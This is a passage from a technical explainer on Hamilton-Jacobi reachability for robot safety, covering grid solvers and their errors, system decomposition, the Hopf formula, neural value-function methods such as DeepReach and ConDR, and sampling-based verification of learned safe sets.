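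Adding a small smoothing term singles out the correct solution. The equation becomes |T'| = 1 + δT'', which has exactly one smooth solution that is zero at both walls. That solution cannot contain a valley, because at the bottom of a valley T' is zero and T'' is at least zero, so the left side would be 0 and the right side at least 1. As δ shrinks, the smooth solution approaches the correct one, 1 − |y|. A limit of this kind is called a *viscosity solution*, after the term for internal friction in the equations of fluids. The value function is the viscosity solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2024) cites a bound by Crandall and Lions showing that the error from smoothing is at most a constant times √δ.

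### How a solver finds the same boundary

For most robots, the value function has no closed-form expression, so a *level-set solver* computes it at the points of a grid. The solver sets V = g at every point, then works backwards in time, using differences between neighbouring points to approximate the gradient. The boundary of the safe set is the level set V = 0, which usually runs between grid points.

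Each point has a neighbour on either side. The solver should compute the difference using the neighbour in the direction the robot moves, because a state's value depends on where the robot goes next. This is called *upwind differencing*. For example, a braking robot moves closer to the wall and slows down, so its differences should use the neighbour nearer the wall and the neighbour at a lower speed.

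In general, the direction of motion depends on the best command, which depends on the gradient that the solver is computing. A common remedy, the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, averages the differences on both sides of each grid point and adds a little smoothing. This smoothing, which shrinks as the grid gets finer, keeps the calculation stable and leads it to the viscosity solution.

The time step has a limit too, because information must not travel further in one step than the differences can follow. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, compute the longest step as

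Δt = 1 / (α₁/Δx₁ + α₂/Δx₂ + …)

where Δx is the grid spacing of each variable and α is the fastest rate at which that variable can change under the best command and worst disturbance. Suppose that the braking robot's grid covers speeds from −5 to 5 m/s, with points every 0.1 m and every 0.1 m/s. Then α is 5 for the position and 1.5 for the speed, the longest step is 1/65 s, and a 5-second horizon takes 325 steps.

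After each step, the solver keeps the lower of the old and new values of V at each grid point. Otherwise V would depend only on the margin at the end of the horizon and would not reflect earlier collisions. The calculation has converged when a step changes V by no more than a small tolerance.

For the braking robot, the simplest upwind scheme converges to a stopping distance of v²/3 + vh/3, where h is the spacing between speeds on the grid. With h = 0.1 m/s, this is 3.1 m at 3 m/s, compared with the true distance of 3 m. Halving h halves the error, but it also doubles the number of grid points in each variable and the number of time steps. The work therefore grows 8-fold with two state variables, 32-fold with four and 128-fold with six.

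More accurate schemes reduce the error without a finer grid. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use one that uses six cells along each variable and is accurate to fifth order where V is smooth. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) avoids gradients by applying the dynamic programming step directly. It moves each grid point forward by one time step and interpolates V where the point lands.

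### Memory and running time

On a grid with 100 points per state variable, each additional variable multiplies the memory needed to store V by 100. At 8 bytes per point, one copy of V takes 8 MB for three variables, 800 MB for four, 80 GB for five and 8 TB for six.

In practice, people use fewer points as the number of variables rises. The table gives times for two solvers, each compared with an older one on the same hardware. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, a widely used JAX library, on a workstation graphics processor, with both in single precision. Bui and colleagues compared OptimizedDP with ToolboxLS, the MATLAB toolbox that had long been the standard, on a 16-thread desktop processor.

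| State variables | Points per variable | Solver | Time | Older solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | Weekly and Bayen | 0.007 s | 0.086 s |
| 3 | 101 | Weekly and Bayen | 0.10 s | 0.80 s |
| 4 | 51 | Weekly and Bayen | 0.22 s | 3.9 s |
| 3 | 100 | Bui and colleagues | 0.56 s | 3.8 s |
| 4 | 60 | Bui and colleagues | 19 s | 196 s |
| 5 | 40 | Bui and colleagues | 7 s | 223 s |
| 6 | 25 | Bui and colleagues | 24 hours | not possible |

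The rows describe different robots, so the times do not depend only on the number of points. The five-variable time is uncertain because a second comparison in the same paper lists it as 0.72 s.

Large problems have to use coarse grids. In the six-variable problem, an underwater vehicle in waves, if one of the variables were a position with a range of 10 m, its 25 points would be 42 cm apart. OptimizedDP can handle six variables partly because it computes each new grid value in one go, whereas ToolboxLS stores every intermediate quantity in an array as large as the grid. Bui and colleagues consider six variables the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

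For small problems, the solver is now fast enough to run while the robot moves. On a grid of 31 points per variable, Weekly and Bayen solve a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 ms on the workstation and 54 ms on a computer small enough to mount on a robot. If the wind picks up or the floor turns out to be slippery, the robot could compute a new safe set instead of relying on one computed before the mission. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested this in a safety filter. They also stress that their work improves only the constants and that the growth is still exponential, so above four variables they recommend methods that split the system into parts or train a neural network to represent V.

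### Where the computed boundary can be wrong

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that the usual solvers do not account for the error introduced by the grid. That error can make the computed safe set too large or too small.

Smoothing lowers ridges and fills valleys in V. Lowering a ridge makes some safe states look unsafe, which only makes the result more conservative. The simple scheme overestimated the braking robot's stopping distance because V curves downwards as the speed rises, as a ridge does. Filling a valley is dangerous because states that cannot avoid failure can end up with a positive value. In the pillar example, this can happen directly in front of the pillar.

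Researchers measure such errors by running solvers on problems with known solutions. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) did this for problems with two and three state variables whose solutions form kinks, and *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) added a benchmark in which a control and a disturbance oppose each other. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) computed the same set in two ways and refined the grid from 50 to 300 points per variable. The largest distance between the two boundaries fell below the grid spacing. These results suggest that the error is usually about one grid cell, but they do not bound it for a new robot.

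The edge of the grid is another source of error, because a solver needs values for points just outside it and must supply them itself, usually by extrapolation. In the four-variable pursuit problem, where the tube reaches the edge, Weekly and Bayen's tube was initially 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one from hj_reachability. Switching hj_reachability to their extrapolation rule shrank its tube by 5.6%, and a difference in the amount of smoothing explained most of the remaining gap. With both settings aligned, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. Neither default is clearly wrong, but a sizeable group of states is classified as safe under one and doomed under the other. Extending the grid well beyond the states of interest reduces the problem but requires more points.

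A badly chosen margin function can make all of these errors worse. The function g = p³ describes the same failure set as g = p, but it is so flat near the wall that an error of 0.001 in the value corresponds to 10 cm of distance. A margin that is 1 outside the failure set and 0 inside it is even worse, because V is then flat almost everywhere. Its gradient therefore gives no best action, and smoothing spreads small positive values into the doomed states. The usual choice is the *signed distance* to the edge of the failure set, which is negative inside the set and has slope 1 almost everywhere.

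### Making the result sound

The simplest precaution is to require V to exceed a small positive number instead of zero, as Wang and colleagues do. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) suggests an error term that grows with the grid spacing and with the steepest slope of the function. For the braking robot at speeds up to 3 m/s, V changes by at most 1 m per metre of distance and 2 m per m/s of speed. With a grid spacing of 0.1 in both variables, every state is within 0.05 of a grid point in each, so V at the state differs from V at that grid point by at most 0.15 m.

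A buffer of 0.15 m covers the gaps between grid points, but not the errors in the grid values, which accumulate over hundreds of steps. A buffer makes the result sound only if someone has proved a bound E on the total error. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates V by random sampling instead of on a grid. It uses such a bound to classify a state as safe if its computed value is above E, unsafe if it is below −E, and undetermined in between. Because the method uses samples, its bound holds only with a stated probability.

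*A Quantitative Approach* accounts for the error by computing two functions over the grid, one that is never above the true V and one that is never below it. If the lower function is positive at a state, that state is certainly safe. One general way to obtain a lower function is to give each grid cell the lower of two values, the lowest margin anywhere in the cell and the worst value among all the cells its states could enter under the best command. Trying only some of the commands can only lower the result, so it is still a valid lower bound. An upper function has to account for every command, so the paper's upper bound requires a finite set of them. The paper's method works in discrete time, so a claim about the moments between steps needs a separate argument.

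One can also accept the solver's output as a guess and prove afterwards that it is safe. Let W be any smooth function that is never greater than g and satisfies

max_u min_d ∇W · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0

at every state. The controller can then always keep W from falling. If W starts out positive it stays positive, and so does the margin. It makes no difference how anyone found W, and the same argument works for a learned value function.

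For the braking robot, suppose a coarse calculation suggested W = p − v²/2.5 for v > 0 and W = p otherwise. For v > 0, the left side is −v + 1.5 × 2v/2.5 = 0.2v, so W passes. With 3.5 in place of 2.5, the left side would be about −0.14v and W would correctly fail, because the robot needs more room than v²/3.5 to stop. The function that passes requires 3.6 m at 3 m/s instead of 3 m, and the extra 0.6 m allows for small errors in W.

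## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability beyond six dimensions

A grid solver took a day for six state variables with 25 points each, and a common model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has 13 state variables. Splitting the system into smaller ones avoids the full grid with the least computation. If the system can't be split but its dynamics are linear, a formula can give the value one state at a time. For other systems, researchers train a neural network to represent the value function V.

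### Splitting the system

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, showed that subsystems can share variables and commands and still give an exact answer. Their simplest example is a car that drives at constant speed v and chooses its turn rate ω. With position (x, y) and heading θ,

x' = v cos θ,  y' = v sin θ,  θ' = ω

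The equation for x doesn't involve y, and vice versa, so (x, θ) and (y, θ) are each a self-contained system.

Suppose the obstacle is a square, |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 0.5. The car is inside it only if both conditions hold, so steering that keeps either x or y out of its range at a given moment keeps the car out of the square at that moment. The states from which the car cannot avoid the square at that moment are therefore exactly those from which neither subsystem can avoid its own range. With 251 grid points per variable, the full calculation took 80 minutes and the split one took 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable.

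Collisions at any time up to the horizon are harder to handle because the subsystem tubes don't record when the car enters each range. A car can cross |x| ≤ 0.5 in the first second and |y| ≤ 0.5 in the third without touching the square. Chen and colleagues therefore compute, for each moment, the states from which a collision at that moment is unavoidable, and take the union of these sets. The union always lies inside the true tube, so it can miss unsafe states. This can happen even if none of the sets is empty, although Chen and colleagues state that the union and the tube are then equal. For example, the braking robot, without a disturbance, cannot stop in time if it is 1 m from a barrier 1 cm thick and approaching at 3 m/s. It hits the barrier after 0.30 s if it accelerates fully and after 0.38 s if it brakes fully. There is no single moment at which every command puts it inside the barrier,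 so the union misses this state. Adding a thick wall elsewhere would keep the sets from being empty, but the union would still miss it.

The saving is much larger for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover, which assumes small tilts. Each horizontal direction has four variables (position, speed, tilt and tilt rate), and the vertical direction has two (altitude and climb speed). Each of these three groups also has its own command. With 100 points per variable, the three grids have about 2 × 10⁸ points together, compared with 10²⁰ for a single grid. One copy of V takes 1.6 GB instead of 800 million terabytes.

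If the same gust pushes on several subsystems, the result becomes conservative, because each subsystem's calculation uses the gust that is worst for that subsystem.

### Leaking corners

Splitting can fail when the robot has to avoid several failures with one command. Suppose, again without disturbances, that the braking robot is 2.5 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. A cart 0.5 m behind it is also moving at 3 m/s and can brake at only 1 m/s². If the robot brakes fully, its margin to the wall is 2.5 − 9/4 = 0.25 m. If it doesn't brake, its gap to the cart never falls below 0.5 m. The smaller of these separately calculated values is positive, but the cart needs 4.5 m to stop and has only 3 m before the wall, so a collision is certain.

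*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues) defines *leaking corners* as the states where the combined value differs from the true one. They can occur when the robot must avoid both of two failures or reach two goals at once, and the combined value there is too optimistic. The two requirements don't conflict if they depend on separate commands, unless those commands share a limit. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s in every direction cannot move at 1 m/s along both axes at once.

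The repair that He and colleagues propose starts from states where the subsystem values nearly agree, since neither failure clearly takes priority there. It recomputes V at those states with the full dynamics, then moves to neighbouring points as long as values keep changing. In a test with two state variables and ten time steps, the initial search flagged 1,001 points when 1,344 were wrong, and spreading to neighbours corrected the rest. For a quadrotor with six state variables and 21 points per variable, a single step of 0.02 s left 3.9 million wrong values, about 4.5% of the grid. The repair removed all of them but took 47 s, compared with 2.4 s for the split calculation. It also needs the full grid, so it doesn't make ten-variable systems feasible.

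Other systems can't be split because each part depends on the other's variables. Bansal and colleagues describe a way to treat such a variable as a disturbance, so that the direction of the error is known. The result can be very conservative. If the braking robot's speed were treated as a disturbance between −5 and 5 m/s, the worst case would always be full speed towards the wall, and no position within 25 m of the wall would count as safe over 5 seconds.

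### The Hopf formula

For linear dynamics x' = Ax + Bu, an optimisation can give the value at a single state without a grid. It requires a convex margin g, such as the signed distance to a convex obstacle. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, g(x) = max_q {q·x − g\*(q)}, where q is the slope of a plane and g\* sets its height. The best margin at the end of a horizon T is then a maximum over commands of a maximum over slopes. Two maxima can change places, which gives

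V(x) = max_q { q·e^(AT)x − g\*(q) + ∫₀ᵀ max_u q·e^(A(T−s))Bu ds }

The first two terms give the height of the plane at the state the robot would drift to without commands, and the integral adds the gain from the best commands. For ten state variables, the optimiser searches over a vector q of ten numbers instead of 10²⁰ grid points. If it stops at a poor q, the resulting value is too low, which is an error on the safe side.

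For the braking robot without a disturbance, g = p has only one slope, and the formula gives p − vT + T². This is lowest at T = v/2, where it equals p − v²/4, as before. Full braking is the best command for every T here, but in general the best command may depend on T, and combining the values for different T can then leak in the same way as combining subsystems.

The formula needs further conditions when there is a disturbance, because the disturbance adds a minimum that cannot always be swapped with a maximum. For nonlinear robots, one can apply the formula to a linearised model and use the results to train a network. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, object that these results are for the linearised robot, so the training depends heavily on their quality.

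### Training a network on the equation

*DeepReach*, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. It needs no grid and no examples of correct values. Each training step draws random states and times, puts the network's output and its slopes into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and adjusts the weights to bring the result, called the *residual*, closer to zero. For the earlier guess W = p − v²/2.5, the two terms in the equation are 3.6 and 0.6 at 3 m/s, and the residual is the smaller one, 0.6.

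The neurons apply a sine instead of a ReLU because the residual depends on the network's slopes, which vary smoothly with sines but jump between constant values with ReLUs. Training begins at the final time, where V = g, and gradually extends to earlier times, because errors at later times carry over to earlier ones.

A function with a small residual can still be wrong. As in the corridor example, a wrong function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at its kinks, and random samples almost never land on a kink. This may be why DeepReach failed on a drone that only moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling, a problem with two state variables and one constant. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the states DeepReach classified as safe led to a crash.

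One fix builds the known final values into the network:

V(x, t) = g(x) + (T − t) · N(x, t)

Here N is the network's output. At t = T the second term is zero, so V equals g for any weights. Feng, Qiu and Bansal tested DeepReach with this fix on the same type of drone, and it still classified far too many states as safe.

Their own fix adds examples of approximately correct values from model predictive control, which plans by simulating possible commands. From a random state, it simulates 100 variations on a command sequence and keeps the one whose smallest margin is largest. It then varies that sequence in the same way, for ten rounds in all. The robot could follow the final sequence, so the smallest margin along it is a lower bound on V, apart from time-step error. For example, without a disturbance, the braking robot has a value of 2.75 m when it is 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s. A sampled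 sequence that brakes at 1.8 m/s² would give 2.5 m. Every later state along the best run supplies another example, so 300 starting states yielded about 10,000 examples in a second.

The network first learns from the examples alone, then from both the examples and the residual while the horizon grows. After every 0.2 s of horizon, the method generates new examples and uses the learned V to account for the time beyond them. A final phase gives extra weight to states that the network wrongly classifies as safe. On the vertical drone, the mean squared error fell from 7.81 to 0.009. Training on ten million examples without the residual reduced it only to 0.41. When Feng, Qiu and Bansal trained on all times at once instead of growing the horizon, the share of states that passed a statistical safety check fell from 94% to zero for a quadrotor with 13 state variables.

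With a disturbance, a sampled run no longer gives a lower bound, because it shows only what happened under one particular disturbance. MADR (MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach, 2025) extends the method to games between control and disturbance by generating adversarial examples. If the disturbance in these examples is too weak, the margin looks larger than it is.

### What discounting distorts

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, needs only observed steps and no formula for the dynamics. It can learn V from the dynamic programming step. Over an unlimited horizon V no longer depends on time, and without a disturbance the equation is

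V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(x⁺) }

where x⁺ is the next state. The learner starts from some guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. This is sure to converge to a single answer if the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two functions by at least a fixed factor. Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the distance, but it may not reduce it either. For instance, if g never falls below −100, then V = −100 everywhere solves the equation. A learner that starts there stays there and calls every state doomed.

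A discount factor γ just below 1 makes the update a contraction. Ganai and colleagues describe two such updates. With the signs used here, one of them is

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max_u V(x⁺) }

With discounting, V is partly an average of the margins along the way, so a large margin now can make V positive even when a collision follows. For example, the braking robot, 2.2 m from the wall at 3 m/s with no disturbance, needs 2.25 m to stop, so its true value is −0.05 m. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about +0.07 m, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. With γ = 0.999, the value is about −0.04 m, which has the right sign, but halving an error takes about 700 updates instead of 70.

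The other update, V = min{g, γ max_u V(x⁺)}, discounts only the future value. It never gives a positive value to a state that cannot avoid failure, but it reduces the value of every state that can stay safe forever to zero. With γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps away contributes less than 1% of its depth to the value, so the learner must distinguish zero from a negative number very close to it. Discounted values can still guide training, and Ganai and colleagues report their use on a simulated running robot with 18 state variables.

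### A contraction without a discount

Contract2Reach obtains a contraction from the way it approximates the equation. It replaces the time derivative with a difference over a step Δt, and the change in V due to the robot's motion with a difference over a step Δs:

∂V/∂t ≈ [V(x, t + Δt) − V(x, t)] / Δt

max_u ∇V · f ≈ [max_u V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) − V(x, t)] / Δs

Setting the sum to zero, solving for V(x, t) and putting back the minimum with g gives an update for the unknown function W at time t:

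𝒯[W](x) = min{ g(x), (1 − β)V(x, t + Δt) + β max_u W(x + f(x, u)Δs) },  β = Δt / (Δt + Δs)

The method works backwards from the final time, so it has already computed V at t + Δt. Only the term with W, which has weight β, can carry an error from one update to the next. The experiments use Δt = 0.02 s and Δs = 0.005 s, which gives β = 0.8, so ten exact updates reduce an error to 11% of its original size. The remaining weight goes to the value at the next time rather than to the present margin, so later failures are not discounted.

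Lee and colleagues proved that the exact solutions of this scheme converge to the viscosity solution as both steps shrink to zero. The proof doesn't cover the networks that approximate those solutions. A general bound for approximate dynamic programming does, but it is loose. With β = 0.8 and an error of up to δ in each update, the resulting controller's value can be off by 40δ at a single time step, even if the controller always picks the best command for the learned V. The dynamics also contain no disturbance.

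The method trains one network for each time step, working backwards in time and freezing each network before training the next. To find states near the boundary of the safe set, it takes two states whose values have opposite signs and repeatedly halves the line between them. For the larger systems, the training target is the lower of two estimates, one from the update and one from a simulated run. This shifts errors towards calling safe states unsafe.

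### Finding the best command without slopes

DeepReach and Contract2Reach use the slopes of V to choose commands, and DeepReach also needs them for training. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use slopes. For each command, the method simulates one step at the lower limit and one at the upper limit, then compares the values of the two resulting states. A second network learns to imitate the better choice. The same procedure finds the worst disturbance, so the method can also handle games.

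The best command over a whole time step may lie between the limits. For example, a robot on a narrow ridge would fall off if it could only steer fully left or fully right. Without a disturbance, leaving out intermediate commands is conservative, and the error vanishes as the steps get shorter.

The method also divides the horizon into windows, each with its own networks, and each finished window supplies the final values for the one before it. On a problem with ten state variables, in which two cars pass each other at a bottleneck within 8 seconds, the learned controller succeeded from 99.7% of the tested starting states, compared with 9% when a single network covered the whole horizon.

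### Benchmarks with and without an exact answer

The table gives selected results. "False-safe" is the share of states called safe from which the learned controller then failed in simulation.

| Problem | State variables | Exact answer? | Splits into parts? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus a constant | Yes, from a grid | Not needed | False-safe: Contract2Reach 0.06%, MPC-guided DeepReach 1.4%, DeepReach 81% |
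| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | No | No | False-safe: MPC-guided DeepReach 0.14%, Contract2Reach 0.24%, DeepReach 3.7% |
| Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | No | No | Safe from random starts: gradient-free 4.8%, MPC-guided DeepReach 0.6% |
| Two cars at a bottleneck | 10 | No | No | Success: gradient-free 99.7%, MPC-guided DeepReach 2.5% |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | Yes | Yes | Mean squared error: gradient-free 0.006, MPC-guided DeepReach 0.007 |
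| Publisher-subscriber | 80 | Yes | Yes | Mean squared error: gradient-free 0.023, MPC-guided DeepReach 0.026 |

There is no exact safe set for the quadrotors to compare with. The simulations test whether the value function agrees with its own controller, not whether a better controller would keep more states safe. High accuracy is also easy to reach on the pillar problem. In a similar set-up, Feng, Qiu and Bansal found that about 94% of all states passed their safety check, so a function that labelled every state safe would usually be right.

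At the gate, most random starts lead to failure because gravity soon pushes the drone past its vertical speed limit. The learned controller saved 4.8% of the random starts and a carefully tuned conventional planner saved 2.1%, but the share that could be saved may be higher than either. Feng, Sahin and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.14% here, measured as a share of the failing states, which make up most of the state space. These false positives make up between 3 and 4% of the states called safe.

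The same paper compares its network with a grid solver on a problem with four state variables, in which one agent tries to collide with another. Of 20,000 starting states, the network wrongly classified 206 as safe and the grid solver 1,569. But each value function determined the opponent's actions as well as the controller's, and a weak opponent would also lower its error count.

The publisher-subscriber system does have an exact answer, because it splits. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, one publisher variable x₀ influences 39 subscribers:

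x₀' = −0.5x₀,  xᵢ' = −x₀ − 0.5xᵢ + 0.4uᵢ − 20x₀²xᵢ

The task is to bring the state into a target region around zero. No command affects x₀, so its starting value determines its whole path. Given that path, each subscriber is a separate problem with one variable and one command. Lee and colleagues compute the exact value from 39 one-variable formulas and a search over the arrival time. The benchmark shows that a network can represent a function of 40 variables, but it doesn't test whether a network can handle 40 variables that all affect one another. It still isn't easy for every method, since a reinforcement-learning baseline had an error of 1.7.

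The version with 80 variables splits in the same way. Its mean squared error is about four times as large, but the margin, a sum over the subscribers, also roughly doubles, which alone would multiply squared errors by four. Errors from different papers are harder to compare. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* requires every subscriber to be close to zero, while Lee and colleagues require only that the average of the squares be small. Feng, Qiu and Bansal also use different coefficients and a wider command range, so their error of 0.0062 for 40 variables is for a different problem.

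Because the exact answer was known, Lee and colleagues could also check the shape of each method's boundary on 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-variable space. MPC-guided DeepReach had the lower false-safe rate, 0.25% against 3.0% for Contract2Reach, but its boundary had the wrong number of separate curves on 72 slices and was missing on 9 of them. Contract2Reach had the wrong number on 27 slices and always found a boundary. Such slices fill a negligible part of the space, so random sampling barely detects these errors. The same check can't be run on the 13-variable quadrotors, which have no exact answer to compare against.

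The largest dimension in this literature is the input size of a racing-car network that Feng, Sahin and colleagues trained. The network takes a 128 × 128-pixel picture of the track from above (16,384 numbers), along with measurements such as speed and steering angle. The car's state has far fewer dimensions, because on a known track its position, heading and speed determine the picture (the speed sets its scale). Feng, Qiu and Bansal describe a similar car with seven state variables. Using the picture as input lets one network work on tracks that were not in its training data.

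This problem has no exact solution to compare against either, so the evidence comes from driving tests. With the learned value function as a safety filter, the simulated car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, while the unfiltered controller crashed in about half. A small real car completed ten laps with the filter without a collision, but hit something three times in its first lap when the filter was off. Fifty trials without a collision are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 5.8% per trial at 95% confidence.

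## Proving that a learned value function is safe to use

DeepReach and MADR penalize positive and negative residuals equally, so the learned value is about as likely to be too high as too low. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with the exact solution of a pursuit game between two aircraft, written with six state variables. DeepReach's value was too high at 53% of the states and MADR's at 47%. Near the edge of the safe set, a value that is too high can make a doomed state look safe. DeepReach classified 1.2% of the doomed states as safe, and MADR classified 2.0% as safe.

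Researchers deal with such errors by testing the claimed safe set in simulation, training the network to underestimate the value rather than overestimate it, or proving that the network meets a safety condition at every state.

### Testing the claimed safe set in simulation

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe a test that works for any learned value function and its controller:

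1. Choose a level c and claim that every state with a learned value of at least c is safe.
2. Draw N states independently from the claimed set.
3. Simulate the robot from each of them under the learned controller, and count the k runs that fail.
4. Calculate from N and k how large the failing share of the claimed set could be.

Suppose that no run fails. If the controller failed from more than a share ε of the claimed set, each run would succeed with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N would succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. To make that probability at most β, the test needs

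N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, this gives 688 samples. Showing that at most 0.1% of the states fail, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, takes 13,809 samples. Reducing the chance of being wrong from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles N, while a ten times smaller ε needs ten times as many samples. The formula does not include the number of state variables, so the same N works for two variables or thirteen.

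If some runs fail, the condition becomes

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer when the failing share is exactly ε. A single failure raises the 688 samples to 920.

Lin and Bansal derived this inequality from both scenario optimization and conformal prediction, and proved that the two approaches are equivalent here. Scenario optimization replaces a condition on all cases with the same condition on random samples, and lets the analyst discard a few samples. Conformal prediction ranks a new case against a set of earlier ones.

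Allowing failures can make the claimed set much larger. For three cars avoiding each other, a problem with nine state variables, an older version of the test that allowed no failures could assure 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Lin and Bansal increased this to 81% by accepting a safety level of 99.974%. The size of the set matters because anyone can pass the test by raising c until the set is almost empty. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) therefore proposes judging a verified certificate by the volume of the remaining set.

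The simulated runs can also improve the value function. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the margins that its own controller achieved, weighting underestimates a thousandth as much as overestimates, and then repeated the test. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no part of the original claimed set reached 99.99% safety, but 19% of the state space did after retraining.

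Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Their bound also doesn't hold for a robot that keeps returning to the failing states. Suppose a learned value function puts the braking robot's stopping distance at v²/3.1 instead of v²/3. With distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 3 m/s, a collision is unavoidable from only 0.03% of the states classified as safe. A test with 688 samples would miss all of these states about 80% of the time, even if every run used the worst disturbance. But if the robot drives at the wall until a safety filter takes over at the claimed boundary, it enters one of these states on every approach.

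### Training the value to err on the low side

ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, changes the training so that the value tends to be too low. It relies on the rate at which the learned value falls under the best command and the worst disturbance:

r = −(∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f)

A function is a *subsolution* if it never exceeds the margin g and r is never positive. The controller can keep a subsolution from falling, as it can with the function W in the braking example. A subsolution therefore never exceeds the true value, and every state where it is positive is safe.

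Givens and colleagues build the condition V ≤ g into the network:

V(x, t) = g(x) − (T − t) · ln(1 + e^N(x, t))

Here N is the network's output. The logarithm is always positive, so V cannot exceed g, whatever the weights.

The network must be trained to satisfy the condition on r. The main penalty applies wherever r is above −ε, where ε is a small safety margin, so r can exceed this target by up to ε without becoming positive. With this penalty alone, the network could label every state unsafe. A second term therefore penalizes states where V is well below g and r is also far from −ε, and a weaker term penalizes values of r below −ε.

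When Givens and colleagues left out both additional terms, the network classified every state as unsafe. Collisions occurred in 35% of runs with a safety filter based on this network, compared with 18% without any filter. The filter constantly overrode the pilot, presumably with poor commands, because it derives its commands from the slopes of V. A value function that is too low everywhere can therefore be useless for control even though it never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

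If training were perfect, the learned value would lie between V − ε(T − t) and V, where V is the true value. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, as in the aircraft problems, it would be at most 0.02 below V, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. The margin also covers errors in the dynamics model that change r by up to ε. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, the collision rate stayed about the same until the change in speed roughly equalled ε.

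In practice, some violations remain. ConDR had a positive r at 1 to 3% of sampled states, while DeepReach and MADR violated one of the two conditions at 25 to 52%. The table shows how often the aircraft or vehicles collided when each learned value function was used as a safety filter.

| Test (state variables) | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, pure pursuit (3) | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
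| Air3D, safe starts, learned pursuer (3) | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned pursuer (6) | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three cars, unverified starts (9) | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, unverified starts (13) | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

Air3D is the pursuit game in relative coordinates, and Air6D is the same game in absolute coordinates. In pure pursuit, the pursuer always turns towards the other aircraft, while the learned pursuer uses the worst disturbance according to a DeepReach network. In the first three rows, the exact solution shows that a perfect controller would never collide, so all the collisions in Air6D's 7.8% were avoidable. Some of the quadrotor's starting states may be unsafe under any controller, so nobody knows how much of its 5.2% a better controller could avoid.

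On Air3D, DeepReach and MADR could also reach zero collisions with a higher threshold, but they then intervened 60 to 80% more often than ConDR. A more cautious threshold therefore doesn't fully explain ConDR's improvement.

### From a residual bound to a safe set

A network that sometimes violates r ≤ 0 can still give a guarantee if its worst violation has a known bound. If r is at most δ everywhere, the value falls by at most δ per second, and so by at most δT over a horizon of T seconds. Every state with a learned value above δT is therefore safe.

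For example, the formula p − v²/3.5 underestimates the braking robot's stopping distance. At speeds up to 3 m/s, its value falls by at most 0.43 m per second under full braking and the worst disturbance, or 2.1 m in 5 seconds. The shifted claim therefore requires the value to start above 2.1 m, so a robot moving at 3 m/s must be at least 4.7 m from the wall, although 3 m is actually enough. The shift is this large because it is calculated as if the worst violation occurred at every moment, while here the violation shrinks as the robot slows down.

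To estimate δ, Givens and colleagues computed the violation at 200,000 random states and times and sorted the results. The violation at rank 198,137 gives a δ that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the sampled region. For ConDR's quadrotor, δ was 0.158. They call the shifted set an estimate rather than a formal certificate because the theorem needs the bound to hold everywhere.

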